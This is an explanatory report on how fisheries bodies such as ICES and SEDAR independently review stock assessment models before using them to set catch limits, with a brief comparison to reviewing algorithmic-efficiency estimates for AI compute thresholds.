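# Independent review of fish stock assessment models, and its use for setting AI compute thresholds

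## What a stock assessment does and why its model is reviewed separately

A stock assessment estimates the size of a fish population and how heavily people are fishing it. Scientists fit a mathematical model of the population to catch records and research surveys, and governments use the results to set catch limits. A stock is a population, or part of one, that managers treat as a single unit. NOAA Fisheries' *State of the Science–Stock Assessments* (2025) puts the number of federally managed stocks in the United States at more than 500. The agency, which oversees fishing in federal waters, carries out about 200 assessments a year. In the northeast Atlantic, the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), a scientific body that advises the region's governments, is responsible for the equivalent work.

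Scientists use a model to estimate the size of a fish stock because they cannot count the fish directly. Porch (2023), in *Stock Assessment 101*, a set of NOAA training slides, quotes John Shepherd's remark that fish are like trees, "except they are invisible and they keep moving around". Scientists can observe only the catch that comes ashore and the small sample that a research vessel nets. To estimate the whole stock from these data, they have to make assumptions about how fish grow, breed and die, and two defensible sets of assumptions can lead to catch limits that differ by a factor of two or more. Many fisheries therefore ask outside experts to review the model before managers rely on it, and they conduct that review separately from the yearly calculation of the catch limit.

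### From catches and surveys to an estimate of the stock

An assessment needs data on catch, abundance and the biology of the species. In the overview *Stock Assessment* (2009), Methot, the NOAA scientist who developed the Stock Synthesis model, warns that extra data of one kind cannot make up for a shortage of another.

Catch data begin with sales records at the dock, which leave out the fish that crews throw back. Many of those fish die, and Cooper's *A Guide to Fisheries Stock Assessment* notes that landings alone can understate deaths from fishing, sometimes severely. Observers on a sample of boats therefore record the discards, and scientists scale the figure up to the whole fleet.

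The best source of data on abundance is usually a survey in which a research vessel tows a standard net at a set speed over a set distance every year. Scientists use the average catch per tow as an index, so if it drops by 10%, they infer that the stock has dropped by 10%. The index doesn't show the stock's absolute size. In Cooper's example, a 5% rise could mean growth from 100,000 to 105,000 tons or from 100 million to 105 million, and scientists need other data, such as landings, to tell which. Where no survey exists, they have to use the catch rates of fishing boats, which can mislead because crews go where the fish are. A declining stock may contract towards the middle of its range while the boats working there catch as much as before.

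The population model links the data by tracking the number of fish from year to year. Next year's number is this year's number, minus deaths, plus recruits (young fish that join the stock). The model divides deaths into fishing mortality (F) and natural mortality (M), which covers predation, disease and every other cause. Both are instantaneous rates, so they add together, and the share of fish that survive a year is e^−(F+M). If F and M are both 0.2, about 67% of the fish survive. Most of the more detailed models track each age separately, using ages that laboratories read from growth rings in the ear bones. The total weight of the mature fish is the spawning-stock biomass (SSB).

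In *What is stock assessment?*, Fisch, Collins and Camp describe model fitting as repeatedly improving a guess. Analysts start with a figure for the number of fish in the stock, calculate the catches, catch rates and ages the model would predict from it, compare these with the real data, and adjust until the match stops improving. This produces estimates of SSB and F for each year on record. In *Drivers and rates of stock assessments in the United States*, Neubauer, Thorson and colleagues (2018) found that fewer than half of the species landed in US regions had received a full assessment by 2013, although the assessed stocks made up most of the landings.

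### One survey, two catch limits

Suppose a survey index falls by 20% in a year in which boats catch 40,000 tonnes. In the simplest model, the stock does not grow during the year, so the catch explains the whole fall. The 40,000 tonnes are therefore 20% of the stock, which began the year at 200,000 tonnes and ended it at 160,000. *Brief introduction to stock assessment modeling*, a set of slides from the Inter-American Tropical Tuna Commission (IATTC), starts with the same reasoning and then adds growth, recruits and natural deaths.

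If growth and recruits, net of natural deaths, added 20,000 tonnes, the stock's net loss was only 20,000 tonnes. If that loss was 20% of the stock, the stock began at 100,000 tonnes and 80,000 remain. A manager who wants to take 10% of the stock would set a limit of 8,000 tonnes if the calculation includes these additions and 16,000 if it leaves them out.

| | No growth | Growth of 20,000 tonnes |
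|---|---|---|
| Stock at the start | 200,000 t | 100,000 t |
| Catch | 40,000 t | 40,000 t |
| Stock at the end | 160,000 t | 80,000 t |
| Fall in the index | 20% | 20% |
| Limit at a 10% harvest | 16,000 t | 8,000 t |

In general, the starting stock is (C − G) / d, where C is the catch, G is the net growth and d is the fractional fall in the index. Here, every extra 1,000 tonnes of assumed growth lowers the estimated starting stock by 5,000 tonnes. We cannot tell from the catch record and the index which column is more accurate.

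Sometimes the data do expose a bad model. Porch works through a stocked catfish pond in which anglers take 1,000 fish and their catch rate halves, from 1.0 to 0.5 fish an hour; with no growth, the pond must have held 2,000 fish. If the catch rate had risen to 2.0, the same formula would return minus 1,000 fish, so something must have added fish to the pond. But once recruits enter the model it has four unknowns and only three equations. Porch's way out is another year of data, with the same number of recruits in both years, which makes five equations in five unknowns. The solution for the starting number is

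N₁ = U₁(C₂ − C₁) / (2U₂ − U₁ − U₃)

where the Us are the catch rates at the start of successive years and the Cs are the catches. If the anglers take the same number in both years, this comes to zero divided by zero, and a whole range of stock sizes fits equally well.

Real assessments use much longer records but still have a milder form of this problem. Methot explains that when catch and abundance have barely varied, many combinations of stock size and fishing mortality fit the data, from a large, lightly fished stock to a small, heavily fished one. Scientists can be more certain when their records cover both a decline and a recovery of the stock.

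Natural mortality (M) is probably the most awkward unknown. Methot calls it the "900 lb gorilla" of assessment parameters. Nobody can observe it on an individual fish, and estimating it in the model from ordinary data may produce a value that compensates for some other fault. So analysts mostly fix M in advance, from samples of lightly fished stocks or from its relationship to traits that are easier to measure. A small error in M has little effect on the estimated trend, but it directly affects the estimated stock size, on which the catch limit depends.

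Assessment reports give margins of error. Cooper gives the example of a biomass of 100,000 tonnes with a 95% interval from 80,000 to 120,000. But such an interval usually assumes the model is correct. A reader who saw only an estimate of 160,000 tonnes, plus or minus 20%, would not learn that another model gives 80,000.

### From the estimate to a catch limit

Scientists interpret estimates of SSB and F by comparing them with reference points, most of which derive from maximum sustainable yield (MSY), the largest average catch that a stock can support over the long term. FMSY is the fishing mortality that produces that yield. ICES's *Advice on fishing opportunities* (2022) also defines Blim, the stock size below which there is a high risk of reduced recruitment, and MSY Btrigger, the low end of the range in which SSB would fluctuate if F stayed at FMSY. Managers in the United States use similar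 thresholds. They call a stock "overfished" when its biomass is below a threshold and say "overfishing" is occurring when F is above one, so either can be true without the other.

A harvest control rule turns the comparison into a catch. Managers settle on the formula beforehand, so that a poor survey leads to a cut without a fresh argument about how deep the cut should be. For long-lived stocks with a full assessment, the ICES rule is:

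- F = FMSY, when SSB is at or above the trigger;
- F = FMSY × SSB / trigger, when SSB is below the trigger but above Blim.

If the reduced F would still not bring the stock above Blim in the short term, ICES advises a catch low enough for the stock to get there by the end of the projection year. If the stock would not get there even with no fishing, ICES advises zero catch.

A rule of this shape can magnify a disagreement between models. Suppose the estimates are 160,000 and 80,000 tonnes, all the fish are mature, the 10% harvest stands in for FMSY, the trigger is 150,000 tonnes, and Blim is below 80,000. At 160,000 tonnes, the full 10% applies and the catch limit is 16,000 tonnes. At 80,000 tonnes, the rate drops to 5.3% and the limit to about 4,300 tonnes, so a twofold difference in biomass becomes nearly a fourfold difference in catch. Below the trigger, the catch varies with the square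 of the biomass because the rate is proportional to biomass and is then applied to that same biomass.

The comparison is a little unfair because it holds the rate and the trigger fixed while the model changes, and scientists derive those from assumptions about growth and recruitment too. If the smaller stock really adds 20,000 tonnes a year, boats could take 16,000 tonnes and it would still increase, whereas a stock with no growth shrinks under any catch. The choice of model therefore affects the estimates of both how many fish there are and what share is safe to take, and reviewers who looked only at the biomass estimate would miss the second effect.

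The catch figure that an assessment produces looks very exact. ICES (2025) records that the advice for blue whiting, a fish that spawns west of the British Isles, was to catch no more than 1,447,054 tonnes in 2025, under a strategy that Norway, the European Union, the Faroe Islands, Iceland and the United Kingdom had agreed. Fleets had caught 1,797,260 tonnes in 2024. ICES estimated that spawning stock biomass (SSB) had been above its trigger level since 1997, and that fishing mortality (F) had been above the rate that gives maximum sustainable yield (FMSY) since 2014. The advised limit and both estimates depend on the model, but the 2024 catch is a recorded figure. ICES's *Benchmarks* schedules a review of the blue whiting method for February 2027.

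### Approving the method apart from its yearly use

In fisheries science, a benchmark is a full review of the method used to assess a stock. External experts examine the data, model, forecast and reference points with the scientists who will use them, and ICES records the agreed method in a document called the stock annex. According to an earlier ICES page, benchmarks take place every three to five years. Between benchmarks, scientists do update assessments, in which they add the latest catch and survey data and rerun the approved method without changing its assumptions. In the southeastern United States, where the SEDAR process organises reviews, NOAA Fisheries also describes an update as departing as little as possible from the previous benchmark.

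One reason to review the model separately is to prevent the people who calculate the limit from choosing the method in the year the limit is due. If they could decide each year whether to assume 20,000 tonnes of growth or none, they could choose between a limit of 8,000 tonnes and one of 16,000, and anyone with a stake in the answer would press for the assumption that suited them. Nobody at a benchmark knows what the survey will find three years later, so it is harder to pick a method for the catches it will yield. The protection is only partial, because participants can see what each candidate model implies for the stock today, and a model that gives a high biomass now may well keep doing so.

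The published arguments are more about labour. Methot complained that many assessments resembled individual research projects, each with its own extensive review, so that several years could pass between collecting data and adjusting a quota. He proposed concentrating review on data and methods that apply broadly, rather than on every final result. The NOAA slides count 107 stocks in the Southeast that scientists could assess and 20 people who might lead an assessment. At one assessment per person per year, the average gap between assessments of a stock is 5.3 years. A benchmark there also had to deliver catch advice by a strict deadline, which left little time to act on the reviewers' criticisms. The slides propose a research phase, in which scientists build and test the method before any catch limit depends on it, followed by operational assessments that apply it. NOAA Fisheries recommends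 the same split in its national plan for improving assessments.

One drawback of keeping a method fixed is that analysts go on using it while the sea changes. ICES considers its MSY reference points generally valid for 5 to 10 years at most. The vocabulary also causes confusion. According to the NOAA slides, stakeholders often criticise updates because they think a "benchmark" is better, but a benchmark may be the first time anyone has tried some of its components.

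### The same problem with compute thresholds

Regulators of artificial intelligence face a similar problem. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), above which an AI model is subject to a rule or a ban. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability developers get from each unit of that computation. As efficiency rises, a fixed threshold permits more capable models. If it doubles, a developer can match an earlier system with half the computation. To adjust the threshold, a regulator would need an estimate of efficiency, which, like an estimate of a fish stock's size, would depend on the model used to produce it. The question is whether outside experts could review such a model before anyone uses it to change the threshold, and certify it for a set number of years, as they do for stock assessments.

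## How ICES reviews an assessment method

Governments and fisheries commissions ask ICES how much fleets can catch from each stock, and then negotiate the catch limits themselves. DG MARE, the European Commission's fisheries department, is one of the main requesters. It asks about both the EU's own stocks and those the EU shares with its neighbours, according to PelAC's *Joint AC Advice on Stakeholder Engagement in ICES Advice request formulation* (2024). The North East Atlantic Fisheries Commission, whose members are Denmark (for the Faroe Islands and Greenland), the EU, Iceland, Norway, Russia and the United Kingdom, also uses the advice. Recipients are free to ignore it. Alvarez, Jacobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Working Group on Widely Distributed Stocks (WGWIDE)*, report that catches of Northeast Atlantic mackerel have averaged 40% above the advice since 2010.

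ICES, rather than the governments that ask for its advice, chooses which methods it reviews. The North Western Waters Advisory Council, a stakeholder body, raised concerns with the Commission about the assessments of certain plaice, sole and lemon sole stocks. The Commission agreed that the assessments needed work but replied that the decision to start a benchmark "essentially rests with ICES", according to The Fishing Daily's *EU Reaffirms ICES Authority on Stock Benchmarking Amid NWWAC Concerns*. The EU and the UK instead set up technical groups to look for gaps in the data. ICES plans to review the lemon sole stock in February 2027, but the plaice and sole stocks are not on its schedule, which runs to 2028.

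### From proposal to stock annex

A benchmark starts with an expert group, the team of national scientists that regularly assesses a set of stocks. WGWIDE, for example, covers eight stocks, and 35 people took part in its 2025 meeting. The expert group proposes the stocks whose assessment methods it wants ICES to review. The Benchmark Oversight Group (BOG) then recommends an order of priority to the Advisory Committee (ACOM), which has representatives from ICES member countries and makes the decision.

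ICES (2023) set out a scheme for prioritising benchmarks in the second annex to the first version of its *Guidelines for Benchmarks*. The criteria include how well prepared a benchmark is, the perceived risks and the time since the last benchmark. Preparedness and risk may conflict, because the stock with the worst assessment may be the riskiest to manage but also the one for which scientists have the least new evidence to bring to a workshop.

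The first meeting is usually a data workshop, where participants have to explain, among other things, why they think the stock's boundaries are where they are. ICES asks them for a map and a short summary of the boundaries even when they propose no change.

ICES can approve a method before fixing a known fault in it, as it did in the 2024 benchmark of horse mackerel. Geneticists had tested 3,075 fish and found three distinct populations, whose ranges did not match the three stocks that ICES assesses. The benchmark participants moved some catches from the North Sea stock to the western one, after a separate ICES group on stock identification had endorsed the change. They also planned to test how mixing between the two populations in the English Channel affected the North Sea assessment. A year later nobody had completed that test, and Alvarez and colleagues think the assessment probably overestimates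 the North Sea population.

At the assessment workshop, typically two to six months after the data workshop, participants decide on the population model, the forecast method and the reference points. In a full benchmark, they must also evaluate whether the chosen method suits the stock. The third annex to the guidelines gives guidance on category 1 stocks. ICES's *Technical Guidelines* (2016) define these as stocks with a full analytical assessment and forecast, or with a quantitative assessment from a simpler production model.

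The 2024 benchmark moved North Sea horse mackerel from category 3, where scientists work from trends in surveys or catch rates, to category 1, where they use a full population model. Participants could not reliably estimate FMSY for the new model, but ICES adopted the model anyway. The 2025 assessment put the stock below Blim, with no prospect of getting above it by 2027 even with no catch, and ICES advised zero catch for 2026.

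External experts review the work throughout and report on it. BOG then checks the outcome and ACOM approves it. ICES wants all this done well before the expert group's next meeting, so that the group has full documentation and the two committees have time to read it. ACOM is responsible for the result, but the expert group must apply it, following the stock annex.

### Three levels of review

A full benchmark takes a lot of work, and many changes do not need one. The guidelines therefore provide for three levels.

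| Level | What it may change | Who reviews the change | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert group | Small, mainly technical details | The expert group | Not stated |
| Review | One or two larger issues, such as an entire data series, the age range or natural mortality | A review group from outside the expert group | About a year |
| Full benchmark | Data, methods and underlying assumptions; it can also provide the basis for new kinds of advice | External experts, throughout | More than a year |

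The level of review depends on how much of the method changes, not on how much the catch limit changes. A new assumption about natural mortality needs only a middle-level review, but could change the catch limit as much as a full benchmark would.

The middle level is also less open. Stakeholders can attend a full benchmark, but ICES's observer rules do not provide for them at a review. Stakeholders therefore could not sit in on the revision of the Northern Shelf cod assessment, even though it might change the advice for their fishery. The stock contains at least three populations that mix outside the spawning season, and without real-time genetic data managers cannot set a separate limit for each. The southern population is below Blim, so ICES has recently advised zero catch to protect it. In September 2025 a "tiger team" of scientists began revising the assessment and forecast at review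 level, and ICES planned to base its draft advice for 2027 on the result. According to ICES's *Tiger team updates on progress towards addressing Northern Shelf cod challenges* (2026), stakeholders could join an update meeting on 7 May.

### From a fixed cycle to a queue

ICES held its first benchmark workshops in 2009 and aimed to repeat them every three to five years for the main stocks, according to its 2014 news item *‘X’ marks the stock*. ICES still gave that interval on its website in 2019. Under the current guidelines, the time since the last benchmark is only one of the factors that determine a stock's place in the queue.

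The actual intervals have been longer. Alvarez and colleagues list the past reviews of the WGWIDE stocks, five of which have had, or will soon have had, more than one full benchmark:

| Stock | Full benchmarks | Years between them | Smaller reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northeast Atlantic mackerel | 2014, 2017, 2025 | 3 and 8 | 2019 |
| Western horse mackerel | 2017, 2024 | 7 | 2019 |
| North Sea horse mackerel | 2017, 2024 | 7 | None |
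| Norwegian spring-spawning herring | 2016, 2025 | 9 | None |
| Blue whiting | 2012, 2027 (planned) | 15 | 2016 |

Only one of the six intervals is within the old target. These stocks all belong to a single expert group, so they may not be typical. But an outside panel that examined Norway's assessments also found that the frequency of ICES benchmarks varies (Institute of Marine Research, *IMR SAR Final Report*).

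ICES has scheduled 12 stocks for reviews reporting in 2026, 12 for 2027 and 13 for 2028. It has also scheduled two benchmarks that do not concern a fish stock, one on bycatch risk and one on vulnerable marine ecosystems. To save effort, ICES groups stocks that can use the same model. Two of the workshops, in February 2026 and February 2027, cover six stocks each, all using SPiCT, a production model that tracks a stock's total biomass and ignores the ages of the fish.

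ICES sets less precise dates for benchmarks that are further away. The data workshop for blue whiting starts on 7 December 2026 and the assessment workshop on 22 February 2027. For the 13 stocks due in 2028, including herring in the Irish Sea and cod at Rockall, ICES has set only the season, spring. Baltic salmon has the longest timetable on the list, with a scoping stage in November 2025, a data meeting in May 2026 and the benchmark at the end of November 2026.

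Long intervals between benchmarks may be one reason the results can surprise people who depend on the advice. If a method has contained an error for eight or nine years, correcting it changes the estimate all at once. At a meeting between ICES and its observers in January 2024, participants complained of unexpected changes in advice after benchmarks, according to CCB, an environmental network that attended. In its minutes from that March, ICES listed large or unexpected changes in fisheries advice among the main challenges of 2023. More frequent reviews might make each change smaller, but changes would also be more common, and every review takes time from scientists who have other stocks to assess.

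### What analysts must follow between benchmarks

Between benchmarks, analysts have to follow the stock annex, and colleagues check that they have. At the 2025 WGWIDE meeting, two or three members of the group audited each stock. They compared the assessment and forecast with the annex, and looked at the input data, the draft report and the draft advice. They also checked the computer code, "time permitting", though time was probably short because the meeting covered eight stocks in a week. An audit like this can catch a wrong setting or an outdated data file. But the auditors belong to the same group as the analyst, and their main task is to check whether the analyst followed the method. They leave the question of whether the method still suits the stock to the next benchmark.

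ICES also runs the Transparent Assessment Framework, an online archive where analysts store the data, code and results of an assessment in a standard layout. Anyone with access to the files, including outsiders, can rerun the calculation and see where a number came from.

Analysts still have some discretion, particularly in preparing the data. When a country lands fish without recording the ages of a sample, the stock coordinator has to borrow samples from another catch, preferably one taken with the same gear in the same area and season. According to Alvarez and colleagues, the group has no specified criteria for choosing these samples, but coordinators document their choices.

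Nor does the method stay completely fixed. The blue whiting assessment dates from the 2012 benchmark, but ICES has changed parts of it since:

- In 2016 a smaller review allowed analysts to use preliminary catch data from the current year.
- In 2019 they began to estimate the weight of the fish in that year from catch samples, where they had previously used the average of the last three years.
- In 2020 they replaced the acoustic survey series with a recalculated version, which made minor differences to the index.

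Each of these changes looks minor and sensible, but together they mean that analysts now run a slightly different assessment from the one external experts reviewed in 2012.

ICES can also revise advice after publishing it. Its *Technical guidelines* include separate rules for reopening advice and for dealing with late or critically incomplete data. A benchmark can also lead to revised advice. After the 2024 reviews of boarfish and North Sea horse mackerel, ICES issued new advice for 2025 to replace what it had published in 2023.

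After ACOM approves a method, another group drafts the final advice and can still affect how the method is used. PelAC (2026), a council of fishing companies and other interest groups, complained that the drafting group for mackerel had contradicted both the benchmark and WGWIDE on which recruitment to assume, although PelAC accepted the resulting catch figure.

### A benchmark in the South Pacific

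Other fisheries bodies have borrowed the word "benchmark" for reviews with fewer safeguards. The South Pacific Regional Fisheries Management Organisation (SPRFMO) held one for jack mackerel in Lima from 18 to 22 May 2026. According to SPRFMO's *Benchmark meeting report 2026* (2026), the meeting aimed to improve the assessment and to supply scenarios for a management strategy evaluation. In such an evaluation, scientists simulate a harvest control rule on many possible versions of the stock before managers adopt it. An earlier draft of the report, SPRFMO's *JMWG Benchmark Meeting Report 2026* (2026), lists 30 participants, of whom 27 belonged to the delegations of Chile, Peru and the EU and one was an invited outside expert.

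The delegations disagreed about effort creep, the tendency of boats to get better at catching fish. If boats catch more per day in 2025 than they would have in 2005 from the same stock, catch rates can hide a decline in the stock. Industry representatives confirmed that better sonar, WhatsApp messages between skippers and AI predictions of where the fish are had all made boats more efficient. The EU wanted to assume a gain of 1% a year, compounded over the whole series. Chile proposed 1% a year up to 2004, then a single correction multiplying every catch rate from 2005 onwards by 0.669. Chilean captains had identified 2005 as the turning point.

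The choice changes the trend considerably. Before any correction, the Chilean catch rate fell by 25%, from 193.9 in 2005 to 145.4 in 2025. Chile's multiplier is the same in both years, so it leaves that fall unchanged. Under the EU's proposal the correction would grow by 1% a year, leaving 0.75 / 1.01²⁰, or about 61% of the starting value, a fall of 39%. The group adopted Chile's version and the EU objected. The chair said that the EU could raise the matter again at the Scientific Committee, and that it should not greatly affect progress on the management strategy evaluation. A regulator estimating algorithmic efficiency would similarly have to choose between a steady yearly gain and a jump at a date that practitioners remember.

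Participants also discussed the latest survey at length. Preliminary results from northern and central Chile put the biomass there at just over 0.64 million tonnes in 2026, down from more than 3 million in 2025. The Chilean fleet's catch so far was only about 30% of what it had been by the same point a year earlier. The survey may have missed fish that had scattered as El Niño conditions developed, or there may have been far fewer fish. One member was reluctant to run the model with an estimate of the 2026 catch, even as a side test.

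The participants had already seen a very bad result when they were deciding how to treat the surveys, which weakened the protection that comes from approving a method in advance. They recommended further model runs that would reflect the 2026 data where feasible and a set of rules for recognising exceptional circumstances.

The model was not ready when the meeting ended, and the chair gave the analysts until 27 May to improve its fit. The report then went to the Scientific Committee in September. SPRFMO's list of the committee's papers also includes an independent desk review of the management strategy evaluation, but no such review of the benchmark.

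### ICES methods outside ICES

ICES suspended Russian scientists in March 2022, and Russia formally left in December 2025. But Russia and Norway still fish the same stocks in and around the Barents Sea, and their scientists now assess cod, haddock, beaked redfish, Greenland halibut and capelin in their own working group. Howell, Aune and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Russian Norwegian Arctic Fisheries Working Group (JRN-AFWG) Report 2026*, stress that the results are not ICES advice, although the group has followed the methods agreed at ICES benchmarks and the existing harvest control rules.

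Without ICES, continuing to use an approved method is easier than replacing it. In 2026 the group revised its cod model so that the uncertainty of the catch data could vary with the size of the catch. It took this approach from its haddock assessment, and ICES now uses it for saithe in the same waters. The revised model fits the data better and estimates a slightly larger stock. The advised catch rose from 269,440 tonnes for 2026 to 312,667 tonnes for 2027, mostly because the harvest control rule accounts for an expected increase in the stock.

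The change may well be an improvement, but the group made it without the committees that would have overseen it at ICES. Managers at the Norwegian and Russian institutes approved the group's report, and one of those managers, the Russian research director, also co-wrote it.

The revision for beaked redfish has taken longer. In its 2024 report, the Institute of Marine Research, the Norwegian partner, said that the group planned to revise the redfish method before its next advice. Two years later the revision was still in progress, and the group issued advice for one year instead of the usual two. Howell and colleagues call the current model rather uncertain, and they have no accepted precautionary value of FMSY for the stock. For 2027 they advised a catch of no more than 67,090 tonnes, calculated by holding fishing mortality at its present level. They warn that the figure could change significantly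 once they have a proper target from the benchmark.

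## SEDAR and the other United States review processes

The Magnuson-Stevens Act, the main law on fishing in United States federal waters, leaves most management decisions to eight regional councils. Each council must have a Scientific and Statistical Committee (SSC), which recommends an "acceptable biological catch" for each stock. The council cannot legally set a catch limit above that recommendation, whereas governments can ignore the catch advice they get from ICES. If the SSC recommends 1,000 tonnes, the council can set a limit of 900 tonnes but not 1,100. An error in an assessment model can therefore make the legal maximum too high or too low.

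### What the law requires

The Act's second national standard requires management measures to be based on the best scientific information available (BSIA). *Magnuson-Stevens Act Provisions; National Standard 2-Scientific Information* (2013), from the National Marine Fisheries Service (NOAA Fisheries), gives guidelines for applying the standard. Its criteria, which come from a 2004 National Research Council report, are relevance, inclusiveness, objectivity, transparency, timeliness, verification, validation and, where appropriate, peer review. The agency declined to write a fixed definition of BSIA because science keeps changing.

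Under the guidelines, managers should not delay a mandatory decision because the data are limited or because someone has promised better data. The standard requires only the best information "available", so a weak assessment can presumably meet it if nobody has a better one.

One commenter on the draft argued that such detailed guidelines would invite legal challenges over procedural technicalities. The agency disagreed because the guidelines are advisory. The standard itself, however, is in the Act and is binding.

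Peer review is optional under the Act, which says that the Secretary of Commerce and a council "may" establish a process for it. If they do, the guidelines call for reviewers who are independent of the work, have no conflicts of interest and offer a balance of expertise and views. The organisers should settle the scope of the review before choosing the reviewers, so that they pick people with the right skills. The time and independence a review needs depend on how new, controversial and complex the science is.

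The Act says that a council's catch limit may not exceed the recommendations of the SSC "or the peer review process". This could mean that both can recommend a level and the lower one applies, but the National Marine Fisheries Service rejected that reading. In its view, reviewers check the quality of the science, and the SSC turns the science into advice. The SSC should not repeat the reviewers' technical review. It can disagree with them, but it should then write a report explaining why.

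### SEDAR, from the terms of reference to the catch limit

SEDAR (Southeast Data, Assessment, and Review) covers the South Atlantic, the Gulf and the US Caribbean, as well as sharks that migrate through several regions. It began in 2002 as a review of a few controversial stocks. The Southeast Fisheries Science Center, a federal laboratory, carries out most of the assessments, and its director chairs SEDAR's steering committee. The organisations that take part in SEDAR and oversee it, called cooperators, include the three regional councils, two interstate commissions and, since February 2026, Florida's wildlife commission.

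The terms of reference list the questions an assessment must answer. Under SEDAR's *Research Track, Benchmark, and Operational Assessment Process Guidance Document* (2023), a planning team takes a default list and adds issues specific to the stock, such as an environmental change that worries the SSC. The team, which includes the lead analyst and a representative of the SSC, also proposes a schedule and participants. The cooperators approve the terms about a year before the assessment begins.

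The data stage comes next. If the stock's boundaries are in doubt, a panel settles them first, which takes three to five months. Participants then list the possible data sets and agree who will analyse each one. At a full data workshop, which lasts about a week, small groups examine the catches, abundance indices and biology of the species, and make recommendations to the whole panel. Fishermen and environmental groups can sit on this panel alongside scientists (SEDAR, 2025).

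The panel decides by consensus. In February 2026 the steering committee agreed that consensus does not require everyone to accept the result (SEDAR, 2026). Participants must have heard all the viewpoints, and the report must explain the decision. The data panel gives the modellers a set of data and a written explanation of why it chose them.

In the full version of the assessment stage, a panel of scientists meets the analysts in a series of webinars over six to eight months. The panel advises on the type of model, its settings and how to measure uncertainty, and then chooses a preferred configuration. Fishermen can advise on how the fishery works but don't choose the model. The analysts write up the data, diagnostics and results in an assessment report, which goes to the reviewers.

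A full review workshop typically has three outside scientists from the Center for Independent Experts as reviewers. Each council responsible for the stock can add two members of its Scientific and Statistical Committee and one further reviewer, according to SEDAR (2025). The panel judges whether the data, methods and results are scientifically sound, and whether decision makers will get an adequate account of the uncertainty. It can ask the analysts for more information, but it cannot give specific management advice or conduct an alternative assessment. These rules stop reviewers from taking over the analysts' job, but they also prevent a panel that rejects a model from supplying a replacement.

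The panel sends the SSC a summary report and each CIE reviewer's report. The analysts may add an addendum to the assessment. The SSC need not require every change the reviewers suggest. It decides whether the assessment can support advice and, if so, recommends an acceptable biological catch. The council then sets the limit at or below that level. The federal agency must approve the council's measures and makes the final judgement on whether they meet the BSIA standard.

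Each stage needs the results of the one before, so a delay in one stage delays those that follow. After the 2025 government shutdown, SEDAR postponed the last two assessment webinars for Gulf red snapper by about three months. The Gulf Council's *Overview of SEDAR Steering Committee Meeting Outcomes* (2026) shows a five-month delay to the review workshop, from April to September 2026.

### Separating the model from the advice

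SEDAR's original benchmark assessments, which had to produce catch advice as well as a model, became very slow as SEDAR spread to all the major stocks in the region. Data providers often had to recalculate figures several times because participants kept making new requests. The steering committee introduced two lighter categories of assessment, but the cooperators continued to request the more thorough ones.

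In 2014 the science center proposed separating the research track, which builds models, from operational assessments, which apply them. The South Atlantic Fishery Management Council's *SEDAR stock assessment categories* gives the reasoning. The research track could use older data and should have no hard deadline, because nobody could predict how long it would take to agree on a model. Data providers would process the newest data only once. In a hypothetical schedule, five analysts complete three research assessments and ten operational ones in two years.

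The first research track began in 2019, and the first operational assessments followed in 2020. The research tracks were very broad and took far longer than planned, which delayed advice to the councils. The councils' scientific committees were also uneasy about basing catch recommendations on the operational assessments. In 2023 the steering committee brought back the benchmark assessment as an intermediate option.

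| | Research track | Operational | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Build and test a model | Apply an approved model | Build a model and give advice |
| Data | Can be out of date | Most recent | Up to date |
| Review | Independent panel with CIE reviewers | SSC | Independent panel with CIE reviewers |
| Catch advice | No | Yes | Yes |
| Expected time | 16–20 months | 3–6 months from the final data deadline | 12–18 months |

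A council that chose a research track would therefore wait at least 19 to 26 months for advice, including the operational assessment that had to follow, compared with 12 to 18 months for a benchmark. The split removed a deadline that had probably also kept the work from expanding.

Operational assessments had limits meant to keep them from turning into benchmarks. If one needed more than six months, or three or more working groups on special topics, SEDAR advised the cooperators to consider a benchmark or research track. But the approved models had no expiry date. A new review depended on compelling new information and enough staff to examine it.

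In 2024 the science center proposed abolishing the research track and dropping the names of the assessment categories. The South Atlantic Fishery Management Council's *Final Summary Report SEDAR Committee* (2024) records that the committee did not oppose these changes but wanted more detail on how the new system would produce assessments faster.

### The decision tree now in force

SEDAR revised its procedures in February 2026, replacing the 2015 version. Managers no longer have to choose a standard type of assessment. They assemble one from components, using a decision tree that SEDAR last updated on 29 May 2026. The old labels are not options in the tree, but they still appear in the schedule, which lists the two current red snapper assessments as "benchmarks".

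The tree, from SEDAR (2026), takes managers through these questions:

1. Does the stock boundary need to be identified or reconsidered?
2. Should participants examine all the data, a limited number of data sets or only specific topics?
3. Does the work need publicly announced meetings, or can the agency do it internally?
4. Should participants consider every modelling choice or only specific ones?
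5. Does the assessment need external review, or is a review by the SSC enough?
6. If it needs external review, how much should the reviewers and analysts interact?

The agency that leads the assessment negotiates the structure with the cooperator responsible for the stock. The science center therefore helps decide how closely outsiders will examine its own work. It has a strong reason to save time, because it planned to have 252 staff in 2025 but had 163, and it had eight fewer lead assessment scientists than planned. A regulator who copied this menu for models of algorithmic efficiency would need to decide whether the people who built a model should have a say in how thoroughly it is reviewed.

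The biggest change is to the assessment stage. In February 2025 the science center proposed developing models itself, without the webinars, and presenting the main decisions to the SSC for comment before finishing. SEDAR (2025) reports that the steering committee supported the idea because it would shorten assessments and let them use more recent data. A public assessment panel would still be possible, but only as an exception. As the pilot, the center chose Gulf gray triggerfish, which SEDAR had scheduled as a benchmark with a panel.

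Cutting webinars may save less than it seems to, because it does not provide more data. When the committee met again in August 2025, it heard that the supply of data was still the main bottleneck, according to SEDAR (2026). The center had also lost half its capacity to sample catches in port.

The committee had wanted the councils to appoint a technical team of scientists and fishermen for the analysts to consult. But NOAA's lawyers warned that a team appointed and convened by a council would have to follow the Act's rules on public meetings. Those rules would not apply if the science center chose whom to call. The committee chose that option in February 2026, so the analysts decide when to ask for outside help and whom to ask.

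The wording of the tree has also changed. The January version gave a choice between "ample public input, time intensive" and "no public input, timely" (SEDAR 2026). The May version mentions only whether there will be publicly announced meetings. It also includes an internal data stage, which the committee had suggested in February (SEDAR 2026). Managers can now choose to have both the data and the model prepared inside the agency and then send the result to the SSC without external review. In that case, the SSC's meetings might be the only place the public could hear anyone discuss the assessment.

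When managers do want external review, they have three options:

| | Desk review | Hybrid desk review | Review workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Individual CIE reviewers | Individual CIE reviewers | Panel of CIE reviewers and experts chosen by the cooperator |
| Contact with analysts | None | One webinar for questions before the review | Discussion throughout, with requests for more information |
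| Duration | Shortest | Medium | Longest, with a one-week workshop |
| Public meetings | None | The webinar | The workshop |
| Reports | One from each reviewer | One from each reviewer | A panel summary and one from each CIE reviewer |

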